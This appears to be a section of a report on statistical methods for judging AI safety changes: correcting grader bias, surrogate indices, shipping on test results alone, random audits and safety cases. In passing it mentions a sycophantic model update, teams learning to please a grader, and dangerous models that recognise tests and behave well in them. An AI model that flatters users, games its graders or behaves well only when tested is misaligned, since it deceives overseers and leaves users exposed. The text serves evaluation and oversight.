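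Correcting a grader's results with error rates measured on one model works only if the grader has the same error rates on the others. Suppose it flags 80% of an old version's harmful replies but only 50% of a new version's, because the new version words them more politely. It also wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies from both. If 3% of the old version's replies and 4% of the new version's are harmful, the grader will flag about 2.9% and 2.5% of all replies, respectively. Correcting both figures with the old version's error rates gives 3.0% and 2.5%, so the new version looks safer even though more of its replies are harmful. Grading more replies would narrow the margin of error around these estimates but would not remove the bias.

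Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two models answered biology exam questions, and a third model, the judge, marked the answers. In one comparison, reusing the checked sample produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. One of the judges tested accepted correct answers from the first model only 9 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while for the second model the difference was 38 points. Fiedler recommends reporting this difference for every model. A developer then has to check some replies from each model, which reduces the saving.

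All these corrections only bring the grader closer to the people who did the checking, and those people may disagree with each other. The same calculation can use outcomes instead of the checkers' opinions. Dean and colleagues use a small number of observed clinical outcomes to correct an AI model's predictions of a treatment's effect. But if serious harm is rare, a small follow-up will probably find no cases, and the correction will contain no information about any cases the model missed.

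### Predicting a later outcome from several early ones

A developer may also have to decide on a change long before its effects on users are known. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome. In a test on a job-training programme in California, employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, and would have reduced the standard errors by 35%.

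The method uses old records that contain people's background (X), the early measures (S) and the later outcome (Y). From these, researchers learn a function h(X, S), which gives the expected outcome for someone with that background and those early measures. They then run a short experiment and calculate

effect = average of h(X, S) with the new version − average of h(X, S) with the old version

Suppose a developer estimates from a mental-health chatbot's records that users have a 5% baseline risk of a crisis within a year. The risk is 2 percentage points lower for users who talk to a friend or a professional in the first two weeks, and 1 point lower for those whose distress score falls. A new version raises the share of users who talk to someone from 30% to 40%, and the share whose distress falls from 50% to 55%. The predicted crisis rate falls from 3.9% to 3.65%, or 2.5 fewer crises per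 1,000 users. The developer has this estimate after two weeks.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. First, the experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. Second, once the early measures and background are known, knowing which version someone used must add nothing to the prediction of the outcome (Prentice's condition). Third, the early measures must relate to the outcome in the same way in the old records as in the experiment (comparability).

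Prentice's condition fails if the new version affects users in ways that the early measures don't capture. For example, it might encourage people to call a friend in the first week but gradually make them depend on the chatbot instead. Users also keep talking to the new version for the rest of the year, so it continues to affect them after the two weeks end. Comparability fails if the old records come from a time when the chatbot attracted healthier users, for whom a call to a friend meant something different.

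A hidden common cause can also mislead the developer. People who talk to a friend in the first two weeks may have more supportive friends, who protect them all year. If talking to someone reduces the risk by only half a percentage point, the new version prevents one crisis per 1,000 users instead of 2.5. Margueritte and colleagues explain that random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it removes hidden causes only from the comparison between versions, not from the comparison between users who talk to a friend and users who don't. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding can make an index overestimate long-term effects, even when the early measures capture everything the treatment does.

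### How well early results have predicted later ones

Online platforms have probably tried to predict later outcomes from short experiments more often than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. In a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments, for example, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time.

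But the participants also identified exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. Facebook once removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

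Safety changes may resemble these exceptions more than ordinary product changes, since they often take away something users enjoy at first. For example, people liked the replies from OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in the short live comparison. But all these platform results are about activity and revenue, so they don't show how often early measures mispredict injuries.

A complicated index is not always better than a simple measure. The workshop's participants found it hard to improve on the short-run version of the outcome, such as activity in the first week as a predictor of activity over six months. Evaluators don't have that option for a chatbot whose users rarely have a crisis in their first week. But *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides some evidence that an index can work. After the first month, its index gave estimates of a treatment's effect that were indistinguishable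 from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

Sigerson and colleagues also describe how an index can fail once people try to raise it. Suppose users who return after seven days usually stay for 60. A team could send everyone a notification on day seven, which would bring people back that day without giving them a reason to stay. The workshop's participants generally thought that an index works only for the kind of experiment it was learned from, so a team shouldn't use one learned from notifications to judge a change in ranking.

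They also warned that an index can look more precise than it is. Its confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. A 35% reduction in standard errors is therefore useful only if the assumptions hold, and a developer can't check whether they do from the early measures. The participants agreed that platforms need at least a few long experiments to validate an index, and that even a few can be very informative.

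### Releasing a change on test results alone

A surrogate index still requires a short experiment with users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a developer can skip the experiment and decide from test results alone. The paper, from the music-streaming company Spotify, distinguishes four claims people might make when they call a test valid.

| Level | What has to be true |
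|---|---|
| Output | The grader agrees with people about individual replies |
| Cross-system | The test ranks different models as people would |
| Unit | Within one experiment, the surrogate explains the whole effect of the change on each user's outcome |
| Trial | Across many changes, the effect on the test score predicts the effect on users |

Developers usually check the first two levels. Prentice's condition applies at the unit level, and a developer can't easily check it for an ordinary test, because the test scores replies while the outcome concerns users. The decision to release a change depends on the trial level, which corresponds to the measure R²(trial) from medical research. Schultzberg proves that either of the last two levels can hold without the other.

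A developer learns the trial-level relation from past changes that have both a test score and a result from a **live test** (a randomised comparison with users). Both contain noise, which makes the relation look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's running example, a customer-support chatbot, the test score is the share of sample requests the chatbot resolves correctly, and the outcome is the share of real customers whose problem stays solved for seven days without human help.

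In this invented example, the true effects of different changes on the test score have a variance of 4, and measurement noise adds 1, so 4/5 = 0.8 of the observed variance is real. For the effects on customers, the true variance and the noise are both 0.09, so the real share is 0.5. If the true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, the developer will observe only

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might wrongly discard a useful test. The correction is to subtract the known noise from each observed variance, which brings the squared correlation back to 0.6. It assumes that the noise in the two results is unrelated. If the developer calculates both from the same conversations, the corrected relation can look much too strong.

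The developer can then work out what a new test result says about customers. If both kinds of effect follow a normal distribution, then for a change that raises the test score by x points, the effect on customers has

mean = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

standard deviation = √(0.09 − 0.216/5) ≈ 0.22

The values 0.05 and 0.5 are the average effects of past changes on customers and on the test score. The slope is the covariance of the true effects, 0.465, divided by the variance of a new test result, which is 4 + 1 = 5. The 0.216 is the covariance squared. A gain of 2 points on the test predicts a gain of 0.19 points for customers, with about a 19% chance that the change doesn't help them or harms them. After a gain of 5 points, that chance is about 1.5%.

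Schultzberg's rule is to release the change if this chance is below a chosen limit, drop it if the chance that it helps customers is below the same limit, and otherwise run a live test. The table uses the figures from the running example. The cut-offs for a 1% limit and the lower cut-off for 5% come from applying the paper's formula.

| Limit on the chance of a mistake | Release if the test gain is above | Drop if it is below | Released | Dropped | Live test |
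|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.9 points | −3.0 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 5% | +3.8 points | −3.9 points | 7% | 2.5% | 90% |
| 1% | +5.4 points | −5.5 points | 1.5% | 0.4% | 98% |

Even with a fairly strong relation between the test and the outcome, nine changes in ten still need a live test at the 5% limit. A more precise test would help. At the 10% limit, halving the noise in the test score lowers the cut-off for release from 2.9 points to 2.4, and doubling the noise raises it to 5.2.

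The limit applies only to the direction of the effect, so a change that makes things slightly worse counts the same as one that makes them much worse. This may be acceptable for customer support, where a bad change means some people have to call a second time. But the developer of a chatbot that talks to suicidal users would also need to know how much worse the outcome might be.

### What can go wrong with the rule

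Few developers have enough past changes to estimate the relation between a proxy and an outcome well. Schultzberg ran simulations with a 5% limit on the share of released changes that had no benefit or did harm. With 200 past changes, the share averaged 3%, but it exceeded 5% in 13% of the simulated histories. With 100 past changes, it exceeded 5% in 20% of histories. A developer of a large language model might have tested only ten major updates on users.

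Combining different kinds of change gives developers more data but can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose that changes to a prompt have small effects on both the test score and customers, while new models have large effects on both. The combined data will show a strong correlation, even if the test score doesn't predict which prompts or which models are better for customers. Schultzberg gives an example in which the squared correlation is zero within each group and 0.81 when the groups are combined. Developers therefore have to decide which changes belong together before they look at the results.

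A grader that treats the two versions differently also distorts this comparison. In the support example, if the grader is 3 percentage points less likely to mark a correct answer from the new version as correct, a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points.

Schultzberg also tried the rule on real data from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for the same articles. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. There were 183 usable comparisons. Both measures were fairly precise, but the corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. At a 10% limit, a new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one on a 100-point scale, so the rule required a live test for all 183 changes.

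This shows that following the rule can mean taking no action when a test is uninformative. It provides very little evidence about safety tests, because the data are about headlines and the rating was for clarity, which isn't the same as making people click. A developer who wanted to use the rule for safety would need a similar record of safety tests and harm to users.

### Why random audits have to continue

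Once a developer releases changes with large gains on a proxy test without testing them live, it stops learning how those changes affect users. It runs live tests only on changes with middling proxy scores. If large proxy gains stop helping users, perhaps because the team has learned how to please the grader, the results of those live tests may not change.

The remedy is an **audit**, in which the developer runs a live test on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise release on test results alone. The sample has to be random because auditing only the changes the team doubts will give an unrepresentative result. The developer can audit dropped changes in the same way to find out whether it is rejecting good ones. An audit doesn't have to delay a release, since a small group of users can keep the old version for comparison.

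Schultzberg simulated what happens when the relation between the proxy and the outcome breaks down for large test gains. The simulated developer considered 150 changes per period and had set a limit of 10% on the share of releases that had no benefit or did harm. Without audits, it kept releasing about 19 changes per period, and that share was 31%. Monitoring the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the developer audited 40% of the changes it released, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four periods, and the number of bad releases after the breakdown fell from 59 to 23.

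An audit rate of 40% is high, and a developer that releases few changes might need an even higher one to learn anything in time. But the rule saves such a developer few live tests, so testing every change may be simpler. Human checks of a grader also need to continue, because the model and its users can change after the first sample.

### Harms that developers cannot wait for

For a harm such as an epidemic, developers have to rely on proxies, but they can use them more cautiously than they would for an ordinary product change.

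One approach is to plan for the highest plausible risk instead of the best estimate. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the best estimate was that AI slightly reduced novices' success, but the confidence interval extended to a 2.6-fold increase. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt something that has a 1% chance of success without AI, and that the trial's result applies to them. The best estimate implies no additional successes, while the upper limit implies about one more every six years. If one success could kill thousands of people, that possibility is a reason for stronger safeguards or a larger trial.

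A developer can also look for evidence that the model lacks an ability that the harm requires. The developer has to test the model without safeguards and with good tools, or a failure may only reflect a badly designed test. The developer also has to allow for repeated attempts. After 300 failures in 300 independent attempts, the success rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, someone who could try 100 times and recognise a success would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

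Several proxies are better than one if they are likely to fail for different reasons. If three tests each miss 10% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only one dangerous model in 1,000 will pass all three. But if 5% of dangerous models recognise all three tests and behave well in them, at least 50 in 1,000 will pass. A written test, a laboratory trial and a search of real conversations are therefore more convincing together than three written tests with the same grader.

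The developer still has to explain why the evidence justifies a release. In a structured safety argument, often called a safety case, it states its overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. For example, it might argue that a model won't make a biological attack much more likely because novices can't use it to complete the laboratory work, its safeguards stop most people with more expertise, and monitoring catches those who get past them. Outsiders can then challenge each claim separately. They might point out that the laboratory trial behind the claim about novices was too small.

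The written argument can still be wrong. If it depends on three independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, there is about a 14% chance that at least one is wrong. The developer should also say before the release which findings would make it withdraw the model or add safeguards, since it will be under more pressure to explain them away afterwards.

| Decision | Main evidence | What to keep checking |
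|---|---|---|
| Which versions to study further | Tests with harmful and harmless prompts | Results on new prompts |
| How often a released model gives bad replies | A grader's labels, corrected with a random human-checked sample | A new sample for each version |
| Whether to release a minor change | A live test, unless past changes of the same kind justify relying on the test score | Random audits |
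| Whether a change helps people in the long run | Early outcomes in a randomised experiment | A few experiments that run long enough to observe the later outcome |
| Whether to release a model that might help cause a catastrophe | Tests of ability without safeguards, uplift trials and attempts to break the safeguards, within a safety argument | Each claim, whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards change |

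A single update can involve more than one of these decisions. If a new version of a medical chatbot can answer many more questions about viruses, a live test can show whether patients make better decisions with it, but not whether it would help someone build a biological weapon.
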